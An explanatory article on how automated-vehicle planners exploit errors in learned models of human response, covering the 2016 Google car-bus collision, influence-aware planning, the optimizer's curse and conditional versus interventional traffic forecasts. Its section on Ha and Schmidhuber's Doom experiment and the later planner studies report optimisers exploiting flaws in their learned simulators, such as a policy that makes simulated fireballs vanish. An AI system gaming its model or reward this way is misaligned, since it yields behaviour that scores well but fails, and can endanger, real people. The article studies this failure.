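# How planners exploit errors in their learned models of human response

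## What does it mean for a planner to exploit errors in its model of people?

An automated vehicle's planner is the part of its software that compares possible manoeuvres and chooses one. What nearby people do next depends partly on what the car does, so many planners use a human response model. This is a function, learned from data or written by hand, that takes the present situation and a possible manoeuvre and predicts what a nearby person will do. With such a model, a car can start merging into a gap that is still too small because the model predicts that the driver behind will brake and widen it. Sometimes the planner chooses a plan only because this prediction is too optimistic, which is called model exploitation. The term doesn't imply a motive, since a search for the plan with the best predicted outcome can choose a plan whose outcome the model overestimates.

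A minor collision in California shows how much can depend on one prediction about another driver. On 14 February 2016, a Lexus SUV that Google had equipped to drive itself was preparing to turn right off El Camino Real, a wide boulevard in Mountain View. According to Google's accident report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, reproduced in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the car moved to the right-hand side of its lane to pass vehicles waiting to go straight on, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, a few cars passed on its left. The Lexus then began to move back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph, and its left front hit the side of a public bus passing at about 15 mph, but nobody was hurt.

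According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the monthly report of the Google project that later became Waymo, the car had detected the bus and "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it". The test driver saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before contact but also expected it to yield, so did not take the wheel. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. The software had begun hugging the kerb before right turns only several weeks earlier. Engineers afterwards replayed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, and changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often than other traffic. Chris Urmson, who led the project, also spoke of further testing, which Motor Authority reported as 3,500 new tests and Fortune (2016) as 3,500 hours of tests.

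### Planning with a model of the other driver

A car may need to count on other people's reactions, reckless as that may seem, to get through dense traffic. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles predicts where each will go as if the car were not there, and keeps out of the way. But gaps in dense traffic often open only after somebody has started to move into them, so this planner may never find one long enough and may wait indefinitely. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the familiar cases of cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers also seem to prefer a car that responds to them. In a virtual-reality driving study, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared cars that always yielded, cars that never did, and cars that responded to the other driver as people commonly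 do at junctions. Human drivers had a better experience with the responsive cars.

Influence-aware planning, which means choosing actions while counting on their predicted effect on what people do, is one answer. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave it a form that makes the dependence on the human model very plain. Write x for the current state of the road (positions, headings, speeds), u_R for the robot car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H for the human driver's. The robot has a reward R_R, a score for how well things go from its side. It looks for

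best u_R = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, g(x, u_R))

where g is the human response model. In words: choose the manoeuvre that scores highest once the person has reacted to it in the way g predicts. The model g contains a second maximisation,

g(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

because it represents the person as a driver who has a reward of their own, R_H, and does whatever scores best given the robot's manoeuvre. One problem therefore sits inside the other. To score a single candidate manoeuvre the software first has to work out the modelled driver's best reply to it. The car carries out only the first step of the winning plan, looks at the road again and repeats the calculation.

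The reward R_H comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person was trying to achieve from recordings of their behaviour. The method assumes that people mostly, though not perfectly, act to raise a score made up of listed features (speed, position in the lane, distance from other cars), and it finds the weights on those features that make the recorded behaviour most probable. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a thesis that restates the 2016 work at greater length, reports that the demonstrations came from one human driver in a simulator, among automated cars that followed precomputed routes.

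The robot's predictions depend heavily on what the modelled driver is assumed to know. Two drivers negotiating a merge are in a game in which each tries to influence the other. Sadigh's thesis gives two reasons for not solving it as one: the computation is intractable, and people do not work out game-theoretic equilibria while driving. Sadigh instead assumes that the modelled driver sees the robot's whole short plan, takes it as fixed, and responds as well as possible. If the plan is to cut in, a modelled driver who dislikes collisions has little choice except to brake or move over, whereas a real driver can contest the merge by closing the gap. Sadigh concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

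The mathematics also shows where an error in g would enter the search. The planner improves a candidate plan by following the slope of its reward, and that slope has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂g/∂u_R)

The first term is what a small change of manoeuvre does for the car directly. The second is what the change does by way of the person: how much the modelled driver's behaviour shifts, times how much that shift is worth to the car. No sensor measures ∂g/∂u_R. The software derives it from the learned reward, using the fact that at the modelled driver's optimum the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero; differentiating that condition gives

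∂g/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

A planner that treats people as obstacles has no second term. If drivers are less accommodating than the learned reward implies, the second term moves the plan too far into the other lane.

### What the planner did, and how real drivers responded

The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The robot car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and straddled two lanes to move a driver into a third. At a junction where the reward favoured the human going first, it backed up slightly. This made it safer for the human to go and looks much like a courteous signal, although Sadigh and colleagues had not modelled communication. In a poster for the same work, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues compare the two styles of planning. A car that treats the human as a moving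 obstacle merges behind, while the influence-aware car merges ahead because its model predicts that the human will brake.

Other planners work the same way but use a different kind of model. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) describes a robot car and a human driver who have to weave past each other. The robot compares candidate plans. If it accelerates hard, the model predicts that the human will probably slow down and let it through, and if it brakes, that the human will probably speed up. In that example, the plan to wait first scored best. In another run, the robot accelerated and the human braked.

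Sadigh tested whether people react as g predicts with ten drivers, eight men and two women, each with at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator seen from above. In the control condition, the robot car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, it was also rewarded for an effect on the human driver: a lower speed, a position further to the left or right, or crossing a junction first.

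All three effects appeared. The drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the robot was trying to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001, where F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them). Their sideways position also depended on the robot's aim (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and it shifted in the intended direction both ways. At the junction, significantly more of them went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). These are strong effects, though they come from repeated measurements on ten people, in a simple simulator, with one human driver on the road at a time. The comparison is also between two aims given to the robot, so it shows that a car programmed to slow somebody down can do so, but does not show that cars drive better when they account for their influence on people. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*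 (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that the planner was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

Sadigh's thesis plots the real drivers against a simulated driver who behaved exactly as g predicts. In the slowing-down scenario, the planner influenced the real drivers in the intended direction, but their behavior didn't match the simulated driver's. This prediction error didn't matter because nothing in the experiment depended on exactly how much the drivers braked.

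Such a model can be far off even in the scenes it was fitted to. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the driver model from the 2016 planner, with small changes, and fitted it to drone recordings of German motorways. They tried to learn a separate reward from each of 5,581 lane changes to the left, but the learning procedure failed on 2,302 of them. They then put the remaining 3,279 modelled drivers back into the scenes they had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the neighbouring vehicles would go. Only 40.2% changed lane as the human had, while 26.7% collided, 15.0% left the road, and the rest stayed in lane behind the vehicle in front.

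The model did poorly under favourable conditions, but this result does not directly show how dangerous a planner using it would be. The modelled drivers looked only a fifth of a second ahead, which may account for some of the crashes, and Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner. The direction of the error also matters. A planner whose model wrongly predicts that the other driver is about to crash will act to avoid the crash, so such mistakes would tend to make a car too cautious. The danger comes from optimistic mistakes, such as predicting that the other driver will brake when they will not.

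### Misprediction, exploitation and influence

Three things can happen when a planner relies on a model of human response, and people conflate them in casual discussion. A car in a slip lane can illustrate all three. Its planner uses a model to forecast what a driver approaching from behind on the main road will do.

In an ordinary misprediction, the forecast is wrong, but the error is not why the planner chose its plan. The error may or may not cause harm. For example, the model might predict that the driver will hold a steady speed, and the car waits, but the driver slows down to look for an exit. The car would have waited under a correct forecast too, since the driver was never going to leave it enough room.

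In exploitation, the model's error determines which action the planner chooses. Suppose the planner is comparing waiting with pulling out in front of another driver. Pulling out scores higher because the model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake. With a correct prediction, the planner would have chosen to wait.

Successful influence can look the same as exploiting a model error until the other driver responds. The planner pulls out because the model predicts that the driver will brake, and the driver brakes. The model was right about the behavior the plan relied on, and the car changed what the driver did. This can still be objectionable, because a car that leaves other people no sensible option except to brake is imposing on them even when its predictions are excellent. But that problem lies in the car's reward R_R, and a better human model would not fix it.

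A thought experiment separates the first two. The planner chooses again with the same reward and the same candidate manoeuvres, but the model's forecast for each candidate is replaced with what the person would really have done. If the planner chooses the same plan, the misprediction was incidental. If it chooses a different plan because the original loses the score that the model had wrongly given it, the planner was exploiting an error. Besides the forecast for the plan that the car carried out, the test needs the other candidates, their forecasts and their scores, which can't be observed from how the car drove.

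### Which of these was the bus collision?

Google's own account shows that the forecast was wrong. It also suggests that the forecast probably decided the move, since the software would hardly have edged out if it had expected the bus to continue at 15 mph. By the substitution test, then, the collision looks like a mild form of exploitation, because the manoeuvre seemed acceptable only under a prediction that was too optimistic about the bus. The size of the gap supports this reading. Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, reported from the bus's cameras that there was little more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle ahead, and found the attempt surprising for software that Google described as conservative. A merge into so short a gap depends almost entirely on the other driver giving way.

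The test assumes, however, that the software was weighing alternatives by their predicted outcomes, which nothing public confirms. Google's wording, that the bus would yield because the car was ahead, would fit a fixed expectation about precedence equally well. Such an expectation can be wrong without any search having picked out the plan that benefited from the error. The test driver's mistake supports this reading, because he believed the same thing while watching in a mirror, without scoring candidate trajectories. This evidence is only suggestive, since a planner can still exploit a forecast that a person would naturally make. CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* describes the software of the time as assessing the scene, generating a trajectory and then checking whether it needed to slow down for anything. That order sounds unlike the nested calculation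 of Sadigh and colleagues, in which the person's response helps to select the trajectory. But the article is a journalist's summary of a talk, and too loose to settle how the planner worked.

It is also unclear whether or when the car's forecast changed. According to the same article, the cars made predictions ten times a second, which would allow about thirty in the three seconds between the test driver's glance and the contact. At 15 mph a bus covers some 20 metres in that time. Either the car kept predicting that the bus would yield through all thirty updates, even as the bus kept coming, or the prediction changed too late for the car to stop. Urmson told the Associated Press that "there was some momentum involved" (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*), which hints at the second, though a car moving at 2 mph cannot have had much. He added that responsibility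 for the collision was "not black and white".

The evidence needed to settle the question probably existed, because California law required Google to keep the data from the moments before and after any collision. A log of the manoeuvres the software considered, the bus's predicted response to each, and the resulting scores would show whether staying put was among the options and why it was rejected. Neither the accident report nor Google's monthly account includes any of this information.

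Google's fix doesn't show which reading is right either, since teaching the software that buses yield less often makes sense under both. If the problem was one mistaken belief about buses, the fix would be close to complete. If the planner was choosing manoeuvres by how well the model expected them to turn out, the fix corrects one overly favourable prediction but doesn't change how the planner chooses. The planner could still choose a manoeuvre because the model's prediction about some other road user is too favourable.

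## Why does optimisation seek out the model's mistakes?

A planner can end up relying on favourable errors even when its model is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic. This statistical effect applies to any procedure that scores several options imperfectly and picks the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Anyone who follows the recommendation should expect to get less than the estimated value, even if every estimate is unbiased.

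Suppose a car compares n candidate manoeuvres. Manoeuvre i has a true value v_i, which is the score it would earn among real people, and the planner has an estimate

v̂_i = v_i + e_i

where the error e_i, which comes from the human response model, averages zero. Let a be the manoeuvre with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

v̂_a − v_a ≥ v̂_b − v_a ≥ v̂_b − v_b

The left-hand step holds because a has the highest estimate, and the right-hand step because b has the highest true value. The last expression is the error on b, which averages zero because the estimates do not affect which manoeuvre is really best. The error on the chosen manoeuvre therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors sometimes change which manoeuvre is chosen. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) contains this proof.

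The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation s. The winner is then simply the plan with the largest error. Its average overestimate is s times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, for which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the formula

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

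where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

If the scores measure seconds saved and s is one second, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans seems to save 3.24 seconds more than it will. Increasing the number of plans a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, only about doubles the overestimate.

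Average disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart, but the figures they first published were wrong. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 when Δ is one standard deviation and 0.07 when Δ is three. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

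Correlated errors also shrink the effect. If two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good or too bad, at least one looks too good 75% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 50% of the time when their errors are always the same. A planner's thousand candidate trajectories are mostly small variations on a few manoeuvres and depend on much the same forecast, so their errors behave like far fewer than a thousand independent draws. But an error shared by every trajectory that pulls out doesn't affect the score for waiting, so it can still change whether the planner pulls out or waits.

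### When overrating the winner changes the choice

Overrating the winner doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the estimate of the outcome is too optimistic, but the option with the highest estimate may still be the best available. In the example of equal plans, the car loses nothing by taking the winner.

A planner can lose a lot when some options are harder to evaluate than others. Waiting in a slip lane has a fairly predictable outcome, while pulling out depends on another driver's reaction. Suppose the planner knows that waiting is worth exactly 0. Each way of pulling out is really worth −s, but the model's estimate of it has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the planner considers one way of pulling out, it wrongly prefers pulling out to waiting 16% of the time. With ten ways, at least one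 looks better than waiting 82% of the time, and with a hundred this is practically certain. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but more options give the planner more chances to find an error large enough to make pulling out look better.

The blogger titotal found the same pattern in a simulation of charity rankings, described in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The true effects of all 30 charities come from the same distribution, but the estimates for 15 of them have errors four times as spread out as the others'. One of these uncertain charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the uncertain group would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

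### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what such options are usually worth. In the normal case the corrected value is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean m_i:

corrected value = α_i v̂_i + (1 − α_i) m_i, with α_i = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²)

In titotal's simulation, the true effects have a spread of 100. An error spread of 50 gives a weight α of 0.8, and an error spread of 200 gives 0.2. If these weights applied to the car, with a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 5 for pulling out (α = 0.2) would shrink to 1.0, while an estimate of 2 for waiting (α = 0.8) would shrink only to 1.6, so the car would now wait. If every plan had the same prior and the same α, shrinking would lower the winner's score without changing the ranking. To change what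 the car does, the planner therefore needs information about which estimates are unreliable.

The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, but a planner has only the estimates. The correction works because it conditions on those estimates, replacing each one with the average true value of plans with estimates like these. If that average is right for every candidate, it is right for whichever one is chosen, so a planner could search a million plans without expecting the chosen plan to fall short of its corrected value.

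But the averages have to be right for the plans that the search considers. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. The practical obstacles in titotal's post include the spread of the true values, the spread of the errors, their correlation and the shapes of the distributions, none of which anyone observes directly. A developer of automated cars might measure the error spread by comparing the model's forecasts with recorded traffic. If the recordings contain mostly gentle merges and the search proposes abrupt ones, the measured spread will be too small. The weight α will then be too close to one, and the correction will leave most of the error in place for the abrupt merges.

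### Searching where there are no data

So far we have assumed that the errors are equally large and centred on zero, at least within each kind of plan. A strong search undermines both assumptions because it can reach situations unlike those in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this happens with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change under a sequence of actions. Developers usually train it on recordings of expert behaviour, but the planner picks actions only for their predicted result, whether or not an expert would act that way. Each prediction also starts from the previous one, so a small early error can grow along the plan.

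*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to driving. A planner that keeps to manoeuvres covered by its training data can hardly drive better than the people in the data. To do better, it has to consider manoeuvres such as braking later or pulling out earlier than competent drivers do. The model's predictions are unreliable for these manoeuvres, and picking the highest predicted value favours the ones it overrates. Logs of competent driving rarely include the consequences of a driver's mistakes, so they contain little that would correct the model. Qu and colleagues therefore generate failures by having partly trained agents drive in simulation, and add them to the training data.

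The spread of the errors matters more than the number of candidates. If plans far from the data have errors with a standard deviation of 5s instead of s, the best of ten such plans will look about 7.7s better than it is (5 × 1.54s), more than twice the figure for the best of a thousand ordinary plans.

The model's errors outside its training data may also be mostly optimistic. *VLAW* (2026) reports that world models for robots tend to be over-optimistic because successful demonstrations dominate their training data. *WorldGuide* (2026) calls this "success bias": a model trained only on successes predicts states close to success even after the robot has made an error. Models of human response could acquire a similar bias from road data if the recorded drivers mostly pulled out when the other driver was going to let them in (see the next section). Considering more candidate plans doesn't cancel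 this bias, because the bias raises the scores of all the risky plans together.

### Planning as the construction of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input adjusted until a neural network gives a confident wrong answer. Attackers usually calculate how the network's output changes with each number in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and nudge every number in the direction that raises the wrong answer's score. A gradient-based planner does nearly the same with a manoeuvre. In the planner of Sadigh and colleagues, one part of the gradient was (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂g/∂u_R), the car's gain from shifting the person's predicted behaviour. If g is a neural network, the software calculates ∂g/∂u_R by differentiating through the network, as an attacker would, and uses the result to adjust the manoeuvre.

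Many small errors in that slope can add up. Suppose a plan consists of 100 numbers (steering and acceleration at 50 moments), and the real driver would not react to small changes in any of them. The model wrongly predicts that changing any one of them by one small unit will alter the driver's braking by 0.02 m/s², up or down depending on the number. If a tester changes all 100 by one unit in random directions, the errors mostly cancel and the predicted braking typically shifts by about 0.2 m/s², roughly what a driver produces by barely lifting off the accelerator. The planner instead chooses each direction to increase the predicted braking, so the errors all add and the prediction shifts by 2 m/s², roughly what a driver produces by clearly braking. A model could therefore do well on random tests and badly on the plans the search produces.

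The comparison is imperfect because nobody is trying to fool the model, and an image has far more numbers to adjust than a manoeuvre. The car's physical limits and a penalty for uncomfortable driving also rule out the jerkiest plans. Still, designers of planners take precautions. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) notes that learned models can have "brittle local geometry", and blocks the gradients that run through the model's state inputs so that the optimiser cannot exploit them.

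Planners that don't use gradients can have the same problem. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this with the cross-entropy method, which tries random action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. In their main experiment, an agent had to get through a door into another room. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, on 148 problems.

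The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan (after 30 rounds) failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

This did not happen in all 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped with the door task, where this failure rate fell from 52% to 37%. It made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because nearly all the actions were already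 within range. The plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

The model's own output did little to help identify the bad plans. On the door task, its predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance, and the predicted end states looked like ordinary training data. Tian and colleagues traced the door failures to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Because of this mismatch, the search chose plans that ended on the wrong side of the wall.

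### Policies that cheat their simulators

A system can also use a learned model to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation, instead of searching for a plan on the spot. It trains the policy by letting it act inside the model many times. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration of what can go wrong. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who scores a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

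Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this imitation of the game. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball began to form, the policy could move so as to make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy had found movements that drew a convenient response from the modelled opponents but not from the real ones, much as a self-driving car might rely on another driver to yield when the real driver would not.

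The policy had unusually good access to the flaws because it received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine. To counter this, they made the simulated game less predictable. The network outputs a probability distribution over what happens next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the simulator samples from it. They trained policies at several temperatures and tested each over 100 rounds of the real game, where a policy that acted at random scored 210.

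| Temperature during training | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, policies that were almost perfect in the simulator did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the real game than in the simulator, because the added randomness had made the simulator harder than the game. Raising the temperature further lowered the real score.

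The row for 0.10 has the largest gap, but it is an odd example of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at this temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Every policy therefore looked nearly perfect without having to exploit a flaw, and the policy could learn nothing from training. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example, because the policy's score depended on behaving in the particular way that triggered the error. The remedy also relied on risk-free testing, which a car developer may lack. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting because they could play the real game hundreds of times.

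Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator. It shows the simulator predicting a successful grasp when the real robot fails to pick up the object. Such false successes reward the policy for actions that don't work.

Some planners show little sign of the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that its planner's predicted and actual returns were close in a test on swinging up a two-link pendulum, even though it plans by gradient through a learned model, which ought to make it vulnerable. The paper credits a short planning horizon and replanning from the real state at every step. That is encouraging for cars, which also replan many times a second. But the test covered one task with 30 episodes, and a pendulum's motion is much easier to learn than a driver's reactions. Replanning also helps only while the car can still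 back out. Once it has moved into a gap, it may have no good plan left when the forecast changes.

These experiments show that search and training can exploit learned models of rooms, robot arms and game monsters, but none of them involves a model of a person. The mathematics gives no reason to expect models of people to be exempt. How often they are exploited is a separate empirical question.

### When a wrong forecast does no harm

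A planner uses its estimates only to choose a plan, so errors that don't change its choice do no harm. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, or distorts the scores without changing their order, the car drives exactly as it would with a perfect model. Even a large error on a single plan is harmless if it doesn't move that plan into or out of first place. The exception is a planner that also applies a fixed limit, for example by rejecting any plan with a collision risk above one in a thousand. An error that lowers every risk estimate by the same amount could then let through a plan that the car should have rejected.

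Small errors can do only limited damage. If no estimate is off by more than ε, then with a and b as before

v_a ≥ v̂_a − ε ≥ v̂_b − ε ≥ v_b − 2ε

so the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the best plan beats all the others by more than 2ε, the planner is certain to find it. A car choosing between waiting and a merge that would end in a collision may therefore get by with a crude model, as long as the model is never off by more than half the difference between them.

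Selection also favours optimistic errors, the more dangerous kind, because the search tends to discard underrated plans and keep overrated ones.

Driving software sometimes plans well despite imperfect forecasts. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined what a driving network internally predicts about surrounding vehicles and how those predictions affect its own plan. The plan sometimes stayed close to what the recorded vehicle had done, even though the predictions about other vehicles were imperfect.

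*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the point about ranking into a definition. Two models, one of which can be reality, are exploitable if there is a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Here J_T(π) is the average total reward of policy π if the world behaves as model T describes. By this definition, an inaccurate model is still safe if it never reverses the order of two policies.

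The paper then proves that such safety is nearly impossible when there are many policies to choose from. If policies may change over time in any way, two models will always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies. These theorems show that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or lose much if it does. A car has a much easier case, since it compares a limited number of manoeuvres over a few seconds. The paper also proves that a short enough planning horizon rules out all but small reversals.

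### Why forecast accuracy says little about planning quality

Developers usually judge a human response model by its average error on recorded traffic. A planner can still produce poor plans when this error is low, because it uses the model to forecast responses to manoeuvres it generates itself, and the average covers only situations that occurred in the recordings. The average also weights every forecast equally, although the planner acts only on the forecast for the plan it selects. That forecast is more likely than the others to be too favourable, because an error in a plan's favour makes the planner more likely to select it.

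A less accurate model can therefore be better for planning. Suppose model A always underestimates how hard other drivers will brake by the same modest amount, and this lowers every plan's score equally. The ranking of plans is unchanged, so the planner still chooses correctly. Model B is perfect for 99% of candidate manoeuvres but wrongly predicts that other drivers will yield generously for the other 1%. B could easily have the lower average error. But if each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, a planner that compares 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one flawed manoeuvre, and with 1,000 candidates it is almost certain to. If the error gives a flawed manoeuvre the highest score, the planner will choose it and rely on other drivers yielding when they won't.

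Driving research has begun to reflect this. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate safety within a lane-change planner. It warns that such a network's prediction accuracy may not reflect how it performs inside a planner, and compares complete planners by their costs, collisions and failures to find a plan. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) considers it unclear whether learned traffic simulators tuned to score well on a standard realism benchmark are suitable for training a driving policy, and proposes additional measures.

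*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reports that accurate forecasting models have so far brought only marginal benefits to interactive planning. On nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark, the strongest earlier planners that reason about other vehicles assume that those vehicles will keep their present velocity. That forecast is often wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the planner's own car does, so no manoeuvre can make it predict that another vehicle will yield.

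Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to other causes, including forecasting models that ignore the car's intended manoeuvre and networks that have to learn prediction and planning at once, so exploitation may not be the explanation. Their own planner uses predicted reactions and outperforms the earlier planners on the benchmark. They also keep each plan close to the manoeuvre for which the planner requested the forecast, because the predicted reaction may not hold further away.

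## Why can a model learned from recorded traffic promise a yield that never comes?

A human response model can describe recorded traffic perfectly and still be far too optimistic when a planner uses it. People mostly pull out when they can tell that the other driver will let them, so a model trained on their driving will associate pulling out with the other driver yielding. An automated car that relies on this association may pull out in front of drivers a person would have waited for.

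Suppose a developer has recordings of 100 encounters at a junction where one driver wants to pull out and another has priority. The driver with priority yields in 60 of them. The first driver pulls out in 95% of those 60 encounters and in 5% of the other 40.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver does not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| Driver waits | 3 | 38 | 41 |
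| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Drivers went in 59 cases and got a yield in 57 of them, or about 97%. That figure is a conditional prediction, a forecast of what the other driver does in recorded cases where somebody happened to go. A planner needs an interventional prediction, a forecast of what the other driver does if the car goes regardless. If going does not change the other driver's disposition, a car that always goes meets all 100 drivers and gets a yield from 60. Causal inference writes "do" for an action that somebody imposes instead of merely observing:

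P(yield | go) = 57/59 ≈ 0.97

P(yield | do(go)) = 0.60

Suppose the car gets 1 point if the other driver yields, loses 10 if the driver does not, and gets 0 for waiting. Under the conditional forecast, going appears to be worth (57 × 1 − 2 × 10)/59, or about +0.63 points. Its real value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. Going is better than waiting only if at least 91% of drivers yield, so the wrong forecast reverses the decision. The recorded drivers gained an average of 0.37 points per encounter with the same manoeuvre because they waited for 38 of the 40 drivers who did not yield.

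Collecting more recordings would not help, since 97% is correct for the recordings. The planner also does not need a long search to find this error, because at every encounter the error raises the score of going.

We can't tell from the recordings how large the error is. The same table could come from a town where drivers pull out at random, and 97% of people give way to anyone who pulls out but only 7% to someone who waits. The conditional forecast would then be right for the planner. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, with some drivers braking because a car has pulled out. In the example, pulling out breaks even only if it causes 77% of the drivers who would otherwise not yield to do so.

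Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state when the two forecasts agree. Let H be the history that the model receives, and let w be everything else that matters about the situation, such as the other driver's intentions. Written out, the forecasts are

conditional: Σ_w P(yield | w, go) · P(w | H, go)

interventional: Σ_w P(yield | w, go) · P(w | H)

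They coincide only when the recorded action carries no information about w beyond what H already contains. In the example it carries a lot, because the recorded driver may have seen a wave or a flash of the headlights, while the model receives only positions and speeds. Adding such cues to H would narrow the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened in one particular episode, using the rest of the recording as evidence. The substitution test for the bus collision requires a counterfactual, but a planner can make only an interventional prediction because the rest of its episode hasn't happened yet.

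### Forecasts that take the car's plan as an input

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania applied large neural networks to conditional forecasting. They wanted to answer queries of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and used recordings of 19 million traffic scenarios. In 95% of the training examples, the network received one vehicle's whole recorded future and learned to predict how the vehicles around it would move. This extra input reduced the average error by 10% on a test set of more than 8 million pairs of vehicles.

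Tolstaya and colleagues warn that their model cannot tell correlation from causation. In one recorded scene, two cars in parallel lanes slow down because a traffic light changes. Given that one car slows, the model predicts that the other will too, although neither is reacting to the other. The paper suggests checking beforehand that the queried trajectory is likely in that situation. This check would catch bizarre manoeuvres, but it would pass the one in the worked example, because drivers went in 59% of the recorded encounters.

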